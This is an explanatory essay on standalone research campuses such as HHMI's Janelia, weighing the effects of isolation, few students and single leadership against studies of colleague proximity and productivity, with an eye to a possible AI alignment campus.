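# Isolation, scarce students and intellectual monoculture in standalone research campuses

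## What is a standalone research campus, and why build one away from a university?

A standalone research campus has its own buildings and staff, is not part of a university, and grants few or no degrees. Some belong to governments. Others are donor-owned, meaning that one philanthropic body owns, funds and governs the site and employs the researchers directly. The best-known donor-owned campus is the Janelia Research Campus in Ashburn, Virginia, a centre for brain research and microscopy that opened in 2006. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US medical research charity, owns it. France almost quadrupled its number of standalone laboratories of all kinds, to 200, within a decade, according to the review of British research covered in Times Higher Education's *Nurse review says UK needs more independent research institutes*.

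Critics of standalone campuses make three complaints. The first is that a campus that trains few students lacks their questions and labour, and adds little to the talent pipeline, the process by which a field finds newcomers and trains them to become independent researchers. The second is groupthink, a group's failure to test a shared view because its members value agreement or hear no dissent. The third is that everything depends on the taste of one leadership, which picks everyone's subjects. Either of the last two can lead to an intellectual monoculture, in which most researchers in a place or field pursue the same few ideas.

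These complaints bear on whether a donor should build such a campus for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. The field divides into research agendas, each with a shared problem and a shared approach to it. If a biology campus chooses the wrong subject, university biologists around the world are still working on the others. Alignment is a small field with few funders, so fewer researchers elsewhere would be working on the agendas a campus passed over.

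### Janelia in outline

Janelia stands on the bank of the Potomac, 55 km upstream from Washington, on 281 acres of land and a 408-acre island. Gerald Rubin, the geneticist who planned the campus and was its first director, and Erin O'Shea, HHMI's president, described it after twelve years of operation in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019). They counted more than 350 scientists. More than a quarter of the people who worked on the campus also lived there. According to a fact sheet that Janelia issued before 2022, it had about 600 employees and an annual operating budget of $130 million. That came to just under 15% of HHMI's operating budget in 2019. HHMI spends more on its investigators, some 300 scientists whom it supports while they work at universities and other research institutions.

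A scientist who heads a laboratory at Janelia is called a group leader. The groups are very small by the standards of biology. When Janelia opened, HHMI planned for two to six members in each, and in 2019 the 41 laboratories had 190 people, an average of fewer than five each. Janelia's 2025 recruitment terms allow a new group leader two paid scientists for the first five years and four after that.

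Janelia's research money comes only from its owner, HHMI. Group leaders may not hold outside grants, and they cannot earn tenure. Physics Today's *New Hughes Center a Biological Reflection of the Old Bell Labs* (2004) reported a planned first term of six years, with a possible five more; the current offer is up to ten years, with a review at five. Rubin wanted high turnover from the start. "We want people to want to leave," he told Physics Today, and he expected stays of 10 or 15 years but not 30. To make leaving easier, HHMI gives departing group leaders research money to take with them, which also makes them more attractive to universities.

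### The founders' case

The idea dates from 1999, when Thomas Cech, Rubin and David Clayton sketched a plan on a napkin in a restaurant in Boulder, Colorado. Cech was about to become HHMI's president, and Clayton later became its chief scientific officer. HHMI could instead have expanded its existing investigator program, which Rubin and O'Shea estimate would have grown from 300 to 360 investigators. The budgets reported in Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* give a similar figure. HHMI was spending $470 million a year on its roughly 300 investigators and $80 million on Janelia, so Janelia's running costs would have paid for about 50 more investigators. Construction cost about another $500 million.

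So the founders had to show that a campus could do something that 50 or 60 more well-funded professors could not. In its first recruitment announcement, HHMI granted that universities handle most biomedical problems well, and in an interview with Ross Cagan, *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research* (2016), Rubin guessed that Janelia might be right for only 5% of scientists. But in *Janelia Farm* (2006), an article in the journal *Cell*, Rubin wrote that US research had "shifted too far to the conservative", and hard problems that might need 15 or 20 years of work across several disciplines had no obvious place to be pursued. The article's abstract calls the campus "an ongoing experiment in the social engineering of research communities". This engineering meant removing four features of university life.

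Grants were the main problem. Most federal grants covered three to five years, and applicants had to set out their research programme in advance for review committees that Rubin considered very conservative. Scientists whose livelihoods depend on renewal have good reason to propose work that will probably succeed. Rubin told The Scientist in 2006 that the kind of research he wanted might need five years to show whether it was going in the right direction, and ten to show whether it had accomplished anything. A grant-holder doing such work would have almost nothing to report at the first renewal. Janelia's planners therefore funded everything themselves and accepted no other money, since outside grants would have brought back their own rules and deadlines. They also asked applicants for ideas with about a 20% chance of success. Rubin said anyone who offered 90% would have to think of something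 more adventurous.

A review after five years gives scientists no more time than a generous grant, but the founders intended to change who judged the work and what counted. Under the 2004 plan, scientists did not have to publish during their first term. Rubin had also noticed that the laboratories he most admired assessed their own people instead of relying on outside experts. Whether this approach makes for braver science depends heavily on the quality of the insiders' judgement, and that dependence is the basis of the complaint about one leadership's taste.

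Tenure committees also discourage collaboration because they have trouble assessing candidates who have done most of their work with others, especially across disciplines. A young scientist is therefore safer building a separate reputation. Janelia gives no tenure, and Rubin and O'Shea write that contributions to other people's projects count there in hiring, performance reviews and the allocation of resources.

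Rubin thought teaching and administration took experienced scientists away from experiments. New professors stop working at the bench within a few years because they are writing grant applications, teaching and managing a laboratory. "You won't find them with a pipette in their hand," he told Harvard Magazine. The cap on group size addresses this, because a leader with four people to supervise still has time for experiments. Rubin's second reason for the cap was that people have meaningful dealings with only about 20 others, so a member of a 20-person group has no need to talk to anybody outside it.

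Departments were the last problem on the list, and the founders had a specific example in mind. Building a new kind of microscope takes a physicist who knows optics, a biologist who knows what is worth looking at, and probably a chemist and a programmer. Rubin told Cagan that physics departments would not hire the optics expert because they saw optics as old physics and wanted string theorists. Biologists gave credit for the hypothesis being tested but little for the instrument. Janelia has no departments. "We recruit physicists who want to work with biologists," Rubin told Virginia Living.

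The founders relied on precedent as evidence that the design would work. Rubin studied the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, England, where he had earned his doctorate, and Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T. Both kept groups small, had senior people working at the bench, drew all their money from a single sponsor, forbade applications for outside grants and provided excellent technical support. Rubin called the results at both "offscale". The comparison is suggestive, but it includes only successful laboratories. We can't tell from it how many others had the same features and produced little, or which of the half a dozen shared traits mattered. Rubin partly acknowledged this, calling the design a working hypothesis that he expected to revise.

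He also proposed judging the result by imagining Janelia's contributions removed and asking whether science would look substantially different twenty years on. He called this the "deletion test", after a method in genetics. In 2019, Rubin and O'Shea were confident that Janelia passed, in the sense that it had done work nobody else would have done in the same time. They were not neutral judges, and they conceded that the importance of Janelia's tools for scientific progress would not be clear for another decade.

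Janelia's planners decided on its culture before its research subjects. According to the campus's own history, nobody knew which biological questions it would take up when construction began in 2003. In 2004, after five workshops with more than 200 researchers, HHMI chose two subjects: how circuits of nerve cells process information, and new methods for making and analysing biological images. Rubin had asked the researchers to imagine a hundred people with ten years of support, and to name an important problem that such a group would have at least a 20% chance of solving.

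### What the distance was for

An employer can abolish grants, tenure, teaching and departments in a city-centre building, but Janelia's founders also wanted physical distance. Rubin and O'Shea list eight features that set Janelia apart, and the eighth is "insulating Janelia from the dominant academic culture through geographical separation". They concede in the same sentence that isolation does harm, which Janelia tries to reduce through conferences and visitor programmes. The buildings reflect both the separation and the effort to limit its harm. The campus has a 96-room guest house for visitors, as well as a cafeteria, a pub and glass-walled laboratories meant to make residents run into one another.

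Campuses are presumably insulated because scientists pick up norms from the people around them. A group leader who has lunch with professors every day will hear who has won which grant and who has published where, and may start to judge success by grants and publications too. A remote campus can set its own standard of success and surround people with others who accept it. Rubin and O'Shea add that Janelia learned to hire only scientists who actively preferred its way of working, because it could seldom change anyone's habits afterwards.

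Their own account, however, gives some reason to doubt that distance does much to protect a campus from academic convention. Although Janelia is 55 km from Washington, they report a "slow, steady drift toward a more conventional environment" there whenever management did not push against it, with more attention to individual achievement and less appetite for risk. They also identify the academic job market as a likely cause. Nearly all Janelia scientists will eventually take jobs elsewhere, so they have to care about the prevailing system of credit, in which a person's place in the author list counts for a great deal.

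### The case from audit culture

The British astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, reaches a conclusion close to Rubin's. He writes that dedicated standalone laboratories "may be becoming preferable" for projects that need long and intense effort, even though they separate talented researchers from students. He worries about "audit culture", the habit of measuring academics by ever more detailed indicators of output. British universities make appointments with the next national research assessment in mind, which he thinks encourages young academics to avoid risky research and downplay teaching. He also notes that research doesn't have to happen in universities. Most of Germany's leading researchers work in the Max Planck institutes, and most of France's work in those of the state research organisation CNRS. The career that mixes teaching with research is largely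 an Anglo-Saxon model, though much of Asia has adopted it.

Rees considers that separation from students a real drawback. But if audit culture leads university researchers to neglect their teaching, moving them to a standalone laboratory may reduce their contact with students by less than the formal comparison suggests. Rees does not draw this inference, and its strength depends on how much contact researchers at a given university still have with students.

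Rees also sees more strengths in universities than Rubin does. He says they send good students into every walk of life and supply independent experts whom governments can consult. In *Science Superpower*, a later version of the argument, he adds that universities should collectively cover "the whole map of learning", partly so that a country can pick up the more than 90% of new ideas that come from abroad. A campus with two or three subjects cannot offer that breadth. Rees counts breadth as a strength of universities, while Rubin complains that their departments keep disciplines apart. Both can be right, because a university may employ every kind of scientist needed for a new microscope without giving any of them a reason to build it.

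### Four properties that need not go together

Rees's favourite examples are the LMB in Cambridge and the Francis Crick Institute in London. He notes that in some laboratories of this type, charities and industry add to government money. Janelia, by contrast, is far from a university and has few students, a single funder that pays for everything, and a single leadership that chooses the subjects. Each of these four properties can occur without the others, though discussions of Janelia tend to treat them as one package.

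The clearest case is the Flatiron Institute, which does computational science. It is an internal division of the Simons Foundation, which employs its scientists full-time and does not require them to apply for grants. Its ownership and funding closely resemble Janelia's, but it is on Fifth Avenue in Manhattan. At the dedication, David Spergel, who directed its astrophysics centre, said, "Our unfair advantage is New York". Many of its senior researchers hold joint appointments at universities such as Columbia and Princeton, according to the Simons Foundation's *Gov. Andrew Cuomo Joins Jim and Marilyn Simons to Dedicate Flatiron Institute* (2017). Its centres cover astrophysics, biology, neuroscience and quantum physics, a wider range of fields than Janelia's.

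Flatiron's founders had a similar complaint to Rubin's. In the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute*, Leslie Greengard, the head of its biology centre, complains that academia has not found a comfortable place for computational scientists, and the foundation blames a system that rewards new publications over maintaining useful software. The foundation responded by employing the scientists itself, a short journey from several universities. Most of the Janelia founders' arguments therefore support leaving the university system of grants and tenure, but only the one about insulation supports locating the campus away from universities.

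The other properties can also occur separately. HHMI's investigators share a funder but not a single set of subjects, because they follow their own questions at more than 60 institutions. A university in a remote town can still have thousands of students. Even Janelia had a joint graduate programme with the universities of Cambridge and Chicago when it opened, so its small student numbers are partly a matter of choice.

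The complaints about standalone campuses therefore have different causes. The complaint about students would also apply to a laboratory in central London that admitted none. Groupthink has more to do with distance, and with hiring people because they already like the local culture. Dependence on one leadership has nothing to do with location. In 2026 Janelia decided to close two research programmes and concentrate on a small transparent fish (McMurray, 2026, *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*; NPR, 2026), and its owner could have made the same decision for a campus in Manhattan. A donor planning a campus for AI alignment would therefore have to decide these matters separately. The donor could build next door to a university and still impose one research agenda, or build in open country and pay for several that compete.

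## Does distance from a university weaken research?

Rubin and O'Shea concede that isolation harms Janelia, but how much depends on what scientists get from the people around them. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, distinguishes search costs, the effort of finding out that a useful collaborator exists, from execution costs, the effort of then meeting, coordinating and passing on know-how that is hard to write down. Distance raises both. Catalini quotes the economist Robert Solow, who expected to make a career in statistics and probability models until he got an office near Paul Samuelson's and their regular conversations drew him towards mainstream economics. A researcher on a remote campus has fewer such chance encounters with outsiders. Visiting speakers have to make a special trip, and there are fewer people nearby to start a project with.

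Distance can also do harm through the job market, especially at Janelia, where nobody has tenure. A scientist in Boston whose contract ends may find another laboratory without moving house, and a partner there has many employers to choose from. On a remote site, the end of a contract can force a family to move, and some candidates will presumably turn down the post for that reason. HHMI's portable research money helps, but scientists still have no nearby university to take it to. According to Virginia Living's *Brave New World*, Loudoun County gave HHMI a large and controversial tax break in the hope that the campus would attract biotechnology firms to northern Virginia, which would have meant more jobs nearby. Janelia is also close to Dulles Airport and within reach of Washington, so partners would have more trouble finding work near a more remote campus.

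Distance from a university is meant to help researchers concentrate. In 2004 Rubin called the planned campus "the mythical ivory tower" and told Physics Today, "We'll eliminate all of the excuses for not doing science." Some of the people who went there said it worked. Robert Singer, a professor at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York who travelled to Janelia about six times a year to work on a microscope project, told Virginia Living that at a university there are always "fires to put out", and that at Janelia "all of that disappears". David Stern, an evolutionary biologist, had struggled to find one hour a day for the laboratory at Princeton despite generous funding, according to HHMI's *Putting Janelia on the Map* (2011). At Janelia he spent most of the day in the laboratory.

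Distance probably helped Singer more than it helped Stern. Singer got away from his duties by leaving the city where he had them. Stern lost his because Janelia doesn't require its scientists to teach or do administrative work, and an institute across the street from Princeton could have offered him the same terms. Both men chose to go to Janelia, and people who declined an offer or left early might describe the place differently.

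Isolation may also lead people on the campus to interact more, because those who can't easily go elsewhere eat and talk with one another. How much this helps research depends on how much nearby colleagues affect one another's work.

### Laboratories that had to move

Neighbouring scientists collaborate more than those who work far apart, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of being neighbours because scientists who want to work together also ask for adjacent offices. Catalini avoided this problem by studying laboratory moves at the Jussieu science campus in Paris, which was full of asbestos. The French government banned the material from public buildings in 1996, and from 1997 to 2014 a separate public body moved the campus's laboratories in five waves while it cleaned the buildings. The laboratories often had little notice and little influence over where they went.

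Catalini matched 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010 to the laboratories that produced them and worked out where each laboratory was at the time. Laboratory moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. He compared each pair with itself before and after the move, allowing for year-to-year changes across the whole campus. This removes the effect of any fixed reason the members of two laboratories might have to like or avoid each other.

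Sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times more likely to publish together. The rise was about 1.5 percentage points a year, because joint work was rare and only 0.4% of pairs collaborated in a given year. The effect did not appear until at least two years after a move. It came mostly from pairs that had previously used different keywords and cited different literature, though the estimates for these subgroups are imprecise. Laboratories in the same specialty presumably already knew of each other from journals and conferences.

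Pairs that lost their shared building kept collaborating at a rate that Catalini could not distinguish from the earlier one, although this estimate is noisy too. Their subject matter did change. Laboratories in the same building gradually cited more of the same literature, even in papers they wrote independently, and this overlap shrank between laboratories that the moves had separated. Among pairs that collaborated, those sharing a building were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, and separation lowered the chance of such a paper.

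These results support housing different disciplines together in Janelia's main building more than they count against its location. Janelia's physicists and biologists would be among the least likely to find one another through journals. Rubin and O'Shea report that housing tool-builders beside the scientists who needed the tools greatly sped up the development of instruments. This is the founders' own judgement, but it fits the pattern in Paris. Janelia also chose which groups to put side by side, whereas the cleaning schedule determined this at Jussieu. During the Jussieu moves, laboratories did less work with other laboratories on campus and more on their own.

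The Paris laboratories were 170 metres apart on average and about 450 at most, so Catalini was comparing laboratories in the same building with laboratories a short walk apart. If chance encounters become rarer over such short distances, an institute across the road from a university loses many of the same encounters as one 55 km away. Being across the road still makes it easier to attend a seminar, hold a joint appointment or find a job for a partner, but Catalini did not measure those advantages.

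### Scientists who lost good colleagues

Two other studies measured how much scientists produced after they suddenly lost colleagues. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) examined the dismissals that began in April 1933, when the Nazi government expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Within two years physics had lost 13.6% of its researchers, chemistry 13.1% and mathematics 18.3%, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many people and others none, and most of the posts stayed empty for years. If good colleagues in the same department make a scientist more productive, scientists who stayed in departments that lost people should have published less than those in departments that lost nobody.

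Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no effect of local colleagues on output. This held even for the loss of very distinguished scientists, and when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department. In the 2009 version of the study, however, Waldinger reports that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The loss appeared only when the two had written together within the previous four years. Many of these co-authors worked at different universities and kept in touch by frequent letters. They were collaborating this way in the 1920s, before the fall in communication costs that is usually used to explain long-distance collaboration.

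Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, found much the same among modern American life scientists. They identified 112 eminent researchers who had died suddenly while still active, and followed their co-authors on US medical school faculties, an average of 47 for each researcher. To account for normal changes in output over a career, they matched each bereaved co-author with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator had not died. The bereaved co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

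Co-authors at the star's institution fared no worse than those elsewhere. Closeness of subject seemed to matter more. Output fell by 12.2% among the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, although the sample was too small to establish that they differed from the rest. Azoulay and his colleagues describe an "invisible college" of people who work on the same problem but need not be in the same city.

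They caution that their finding on location does not rule out that local exchange of ideas was valuable. A star scientist's death deprives local colleagues of ideas, but it also takes away an ally in the competition for laboratory space, and the university may compensate the survivors. Their estimate combines all these effects.

### Inventors in large clusters

The best-known evidence that location has large effects comes from industry and concerns whole regions. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 inventors through US patent records from 1971 to 2007. He measured the size of each inventor's cluster as the number of other inventors in the same city, field and year. In the working version of the paper, he estimates an elasticity of 0.066, which means that an inventor in a cluster twice as large produces about 5% more patents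 a year. A computer scientist who moved from the median cluster in the field (Gainesville, Florida) to one at the 75th percentile (Richmond, Virginia) would produce 12% more.

Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed more than half of all inventors in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed Kodak's main business, and by 2007 the city's high-tech cluster had shrunk by 49.2% relative to clusters elsewhere. Over the same period, Rochester inventors who had never depended on Kodak or photography became 20.6% less productive than inventors in other cities.

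Later work casts doubt on the national estimate. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that used Moretti's work to inform its housing policy grants, hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend it. Wiebe (2026) examined the two tests meant to show that big clusters make inventors more productive and don't just attract productive ones. The first test tracked inventors who changed cities, but it did not use the change in cluster size that came with the move. The second predicted a cluster's growth from the growth of the same firms in other cities, but a coding error made it calculate differences between cities instead of changes within each city over time. After Wiebe corrected both mistakes, neither test showed a significant effect.

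Larger clusters are still associated with more patents, but their size may not be the cause. Wiebe acknowledges that the data may misclassify some moves, which could hide a real effect. In a post about the comment, *Moretti replication published in AER*, he lists eight further problems and reports that the *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's paper, accepted the correction. One problem concerns Moretti's finding on quality, that inventors in larger clusters also received more citations. That result turned negative under more standard ways of handling patents with no citations.

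None of Wiebe's ten objections is specific to Rochester, so the Kodak case is now the paper's best evidence that clusters matter. Moretti's own elasticity implies that halving a cluster should cut its inventors' output by only 4 or 5%, but the fall in Rochester was four times as large. This suggests that Kodak's collapse hurt its neighbours in other ways, perhaps by taking away customers or local investment.

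Even a sound estimate from Moretti's data would have little bearing on Janelia. Private firms employed the inventors behind 91.5% of the patents, and universities only 4.1%. His "cities" are also whole economic regions that include suburbs. San Francisco's stretches more than 150 km from Santa Rosa to San Jose, and a laboratory in Ashburn would almost certainly count as part of Washington's. He describes a penalty for working in a region with few people in one's field. A campus could face that penalty even if it were next door to a university, or avoid it in a distant suburb.

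A large research facility can also attract related research to its area. Moretti cites work by Helmers and Overman (2017) on the Diamond Light Source, a British synchrotron that produces intense X-rays for experiments. After it opened, related research clustered around it and output rose within 25 km. But Diamond is a shared machine that outside scientists need to visit, so a campus whose instruments serve mainly its own staff would attract less research.

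### Which results apply to a remote campus

Distinguishing between starting a partnership and keeping one resolves much of the disagreement. The newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, which reviews research on innovation, interprets the literature as showing that being close matters a great deal for forming new relationships and much less once they exist. Catalini measured new partnerships and found a large effect. Waldinger and Azoulay's group measured the output of established scientists, who already had partners and kept working with them despite the distance.

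The studies also measured different things. A scientist who gains a partner next door may spend less time with one abroad, and so publish the same number of papers on a different subject. Without Paul Samuelson in the next office, for example, Robert Solow would probably have had a productive career in statistics. Studies that count publications would miss such a change, which may matter more than the number of papers to a campus built to pursue unusual questions.

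None of these researchers observed similar laboratories being assigned at random to a university or an isolated site, which is the experiment a donor would most like to see. Waldinger's scientists lost colleagues but still had a university around them, with its students and seminars. The co-authors in the American study worked at medical schools. The closest match for an established scientist who leaves a university for Janelia is a Jussieu laboratory that lost its neighbours. Such a laboratory kept its old collaborators but slowly moved away from those collaborators' subjects, which might please a founder who wants to insulate scientists from academic fashion.

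Beginners are in a weaker position because they have few collaborators to keep. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local faculty did not affect professors' output but was very important for how doctoral students fared. He attributes this to young researchers not yet having a network outside their own university. When Rubin and O'Shea wrote in 2019, Janelia had hired 20% of its group leaders directly after graduate training, and they planned to put more emphasis on hiring people at a very early stage. Those recruits have the most to gain from good colleagues on campus, and the fewest outside contacts to ask when nobody there knows the answer.

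### Company laboratories in the countryside

American companies put their scientists in open country long before HHMI did. The architect Eero Saarinen's biggest commissions were research laboratories for General Motors, IBM and AT&T's Bell Laboratories, according to Knowles and Leslie's *Industrial Versailles* (2001). The General Motors Technical Center opened in 1956 in Warren, Michigan, a dozen miles from Detroit, with 25 buildings on 320 acres, according to Metropolis' *Motor City*. It housed engineers, designers and researchers on one site.

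The following year, IBM commissioned Saarinen to design a centre for about 1,500 scientists at Yorktown Heights, north of New York City. The three-storey building, finished in 1960, has a curved glass front 1,090 feet long, according to *The Office as Architectural Touchstone* (2008), and its laboratories and offices are in a mostly windowless core. Janelia's main building is also low, with a lot of glass, and is about 1,000 feet long.

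Companies had reasons for building this way that had little to do with research. In Collectors Weekly's *Why Are America's Most Innovative Companies Still Stuck in 1950s Suburbia?*, Louise Mozingo traces the style to nineteenth-century ideas about landscape. Frederick Law Olmsted, their most prominent advocate, called his ideal park "pastoral", and the taste spread from city parks to university campuses and suburbs. Companies built in this style for laboratories and also for head offices, such as the campus Saarinen designed for John Deere, which was complete by 1964. The popularity of corporate estates is therefore poor evidence that scientists think better in pastoral surroundings.

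Bell Laboratories is the most relevant example because it was one of Rubin's two models for Janelia. Its record shows that a suburban laboratory can do first-rate research. But his other model, the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which he admired just as much, is in a university city, and Harvard Magazine's list of what the two had in common does not include a secluded site. If anything, comparing the two suggests that location mattered less than how each laboratory treated its scientists.

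A company laboratory also needs different contacts from a biology campus. IBM's researchers could hand an invention to IBM's engineers, who would build and sell it. Janelia has no product divisions, and its microscopes, dyes and sensors mostly reach the world through scientists at universities. If Janelia lost touch with those scientists, it would lose advice and users.

### Bringing the world to Ashburn

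Janelia responds to isolation by bringing in outsiders. Its 2004 plans included a hotel and housing for visiting researchers. By early 2009 the campus was holding about 15 conferences a year, and about a fifth of attendees came from abroad. In the previous year, more than 20 scientists from Germany, France and England had worked there for periods ranging from two weeks to a year or more. In 2011 HHMI counted 100 visiting scientists from 15 countries in a community of just over 250, so by that count about two in five of Janelia's scientists were visitors. Many, like Singer, had laboratories and colleagues elsewhere, which linked residents to other institutions.

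Janelia has extensive housing on campus. Besides the guest house, which mostly serves conferences and short visits, Rubin and O'Shea list apartment buildings of 60 and 80 units, 21 studios and 34 townhouses. In 2019 HHMI planned another 100 apartments and six family houses. Janelia says about one-third of its scientists now live on campus. It also runs a childcare centre that is open from 7:30 in the morning to 6:30 in the evening, and a pub that serves free coffee every day. Residents save a commute and see a lot of each other, but living on campus does nothing to introduce them to anyone new. The shuttle bus to Arlington, where passengers can change to the Washington Metro, does more to help them meet people from outside.

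Even a short meeting can evidently start a collaboration. In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2017), which Catalini cites, randomly chosen scientists from one university spent 90 minutes in a room together sharing information. Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. But those scientists still worked at the same university afterwards, whereas a conference guest at Janelia goes home to another city or country. In Paris, joint papers appeared only after two years or more of sharing a building, which is longer than most visitors stay at Janelia. Catalini himself thinks that temporary contact may be less effective than the long periods he studied, though it is much cheaper.

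The choice of guests probably matters as much as their number. A conference on fruit-fly brains attracts people who already read one another's papers, and at Jussieu sharing a building made little measurable difference to laboratories that already knew each other's work. Janelia would get more from visitors whose work its own scientists don't follow, and it has at least sometimes attracted them. HHMI credits workshops held around 2011 with identifying three new subjects for the campus: structural biology, the evolution and development of the nervous system, and the cell biology of neurons. Janelia then recruited Stern and the structural biologist Tamir Gonen to lead two of them. Gonen told HHMI that in Seattle he had known what he would be doing in two or three years, and that he found it exhilarating not to know at Janelia.

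## How few students does Janelia have, and what is lost without them?

Janelia has very few doctoral students. In 2019, according to Rubin and O'Shea, they made up 10% of the 190 people in its 41 laboratories, which is about 19 students, or fewer than one for every two laboratories. Half of the 190 were postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and are gaining experience before seeking a permanent post, and the other 40% were scientific staff. Janelia's project teams and shared technical services employed almost only staff. Unlike visitors, who leave after a few days or months, doctoral students stay for years and question things their elders take for granted, so they could do more than a conference to keep a remote campus open to new ideas.

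Janelia grants no degrees. In its first 12 years, 23 students earned doctorates from Cambridge, Chicago or Johns Hopkins for research they did on the campus, about two a year. The later rate was probably nearer three a year, because few students could have finished in the first few years after the campus opened in 2006, and 19 students taking about six years each would finish at that rate. Another 12 graduate or medical students visited for a year or more.

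Between 1966 and 2000, the average laboratory in the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had about three graduate students, five postdocs and two technicians, according to Howie's *Who to Hire?*, an article on laboratory staffing. Students were about 30% of a laboratory's members, three times their share at Janelia. With MIT's mix, Janelia's laboratories would have had nearly 60 students.

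Students now come to Janelia through two programmes with the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine in Baltimore. One is in neuroscience, and the other, XDBio, connects biology and medicine with engineering, computer science, physics and chemistry. According to Janelia's *Joint Graduate Programs*, both are fully funded and Johns Hopkins awards the degrees.

The Johns Hopkins neuroscience programme is admitting fewer people each year. It took 13 of 768 applicants in 2024, according to Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience*. It took 8 of 726 in 2025 and, according to the school's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience Training Program (NTP)*, 6 of 724 in 2026. Most of the programme's students are in East Baltimore, and only some of these entrants will work at Janelia. Applicants who want to go there name one to four group leaders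 when they apply. Even if all six entrants of 2026 had chosen Janelia, they would have added only one student for every seven laboratories.

The decline will probably continue to affect Janelia for years. The programme had 118 students in August 2026, and they take an average of 5.9 years to finish, so it would need about 20 new students a year to stay the same size, but it admitted 27 in three years. Unless intakes recover or students enter by other routes, Janelia will recruit from a much smaller pool in the early 2030s. XDBio may make up part of the difference.

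When the campus opened, Weir reported in *Janelia Farm staffing up* that HHMI expected about 250 resident scientists by 2010, including graduate students. But other parts of the design probably discouraged group leaders from taking students. A new leader has only two posts to fill and may well prefer people who already know how to run an experiment. The leader's first term lasts five years, which is shorter than the average Johns Hopkins neuroscience doctorate, so a student who joins a new laboratory can't be sure it will still exist when the thesis is due.

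The effect of having few students depends on what they would have contributed. Students do experiments and may raise new questions. A field also needs them as future scientists, and when they leave, they connect their old laboratory with the places that hire them.

### Who does the experiments

A university scientist typically heads a group of students and postdocs, who do much of the practical work and co-author the papers. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022) attributes the higher output of professors at leading universities to having more of this help. Janelia has plenty of labour, but little of it comes from students, so the useful evidence is about what students do that other people don't.

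In *On the shoulders of students?* (2012), Larivière measured how often students appear as authors by matching the names of all 27,393 doctoral students enrolled in Quebec's universities between 2000 and 2007 to papers in the Web of Science, a large index of journals. In the health sciences, and in natural sciences and engineering, about 30% of the universities' papers had at least one doctoral student as an author, compared with 19% in the social sciences and 13% in the arts and humanities. In health, 63% of students published at least one paper during their doctorate, not far below the rate for professors.

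The 30% is the share of papers in which a student had some part, and many of those papers would have appeared without the student. In the sciences, about 99% of the students' papers had more than one author, and Larivière counted a student who ran one assay the same as one who did most of the work. Outside natural sciences and engineering, papers with student authors also received significantly fewer citations than other Quebec papers.

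Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2012) tried to find out how gaining a student affects a department's output. Because good departments both attract more students and publish more, the economists looked for changes in enrolment that had nothing to do with how well a department was doing, as they explain in a summary for VoxEU. In 1984, for example, China lifted its remaining restrictions on study in the United States, and departments that had traditionally enrolled many Chinese students gained more of them than other departments did. Income changes in other countries had similar effects on foreign enrolment, and the US unemployment rate affected how many Americans enrolled.

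They applied this method to 23 fields of science and engineering at 100 American universities from 1973 to 1998. An extra foreign student raised a department's output by 0.97 papers a year and an extra American student by 0.84, though the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. Both effects are large. The average department had 46.8 students and published 44.1 papers a year, or 0.94 per student, so output rose almost in proportion to enrolment. The students can't have produced all of that alone, and the estimate includes work that professors could do only because they had students to work with. The study compared having an extra student with not having one. It did not test whether a student adds more than a staff scientist, whom Janelia could hire with the same money.

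*Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) is more relevant to Janelia's choice because it compares students with other members of a laboratory. Conti and Liu had full personnel lists for MIT's biology department, covering 119 laboratory heads and 5,694 members over 35 years, and related each laboratory's staffing to its publications. Howie, whose MIT figures come from this study, reports that an additional postdoc was associated with 0.31 more papers a year and an additional graduate student with 0.14. The Scientist reported that a University of Sussex team also found postdocs more productive than PhD candidates, by a factor of about three.

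An MIT student therefore seems to have added far less than a student in the economists' study. This may be partly because MIT's laboratories were already large, and each further member added less than the one before. The economists also counted papers for whole departments across many fields, so their estimate would include benefits to other laboratories. Conti and Liu's correlations could also understate or overstate a student's contribution if the laboratories that took more students differed in other ways.

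Their results changed when they counted only papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, their measure of breakthroughs. Graduate students then contributed as much as postdocs who had won their own fellowships, and postdocs without fellowships had no observable effect. Technicians made no detectable difference to a laboratory's total output but were important for these papers. Publication in a famous journal is a rough measure of a breakthrough, and a laboratory that is about to discover something may attract good students more easily. Still, Janelia's founders wanted breakthroughs, and a count of all papers would have missed this contribution.

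If the MIT pattern holds elsewhere, the effect of having few students depends on who replaces them. Skilled technical staff would be good substitutes, but postdocs who had not won fellowships would be poor ones. Janelia's laboratories have many staff and many postdocs. HHMI's internal funding makes the fellowship comparison hard to apply there, because fellowships may matter mainly as a sign that a postdoc has beaten strong competition. A campus that selects its postdocs just as carefully could get equally good ones without fellowships.

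But replacing students is expensive. Johns Hopkins pays its doctoral students at least $52,000 in 2026–27 and covers their tuition. At Janelia in 2019, three-quarters of the research staff with six-figure salaries were not group leaders. A donor who hires experienced scientists to do work that students would do elsewhere may pay about twice as much per person, though the scientists need less supervision.

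### Why Janelia prefers staff scientists

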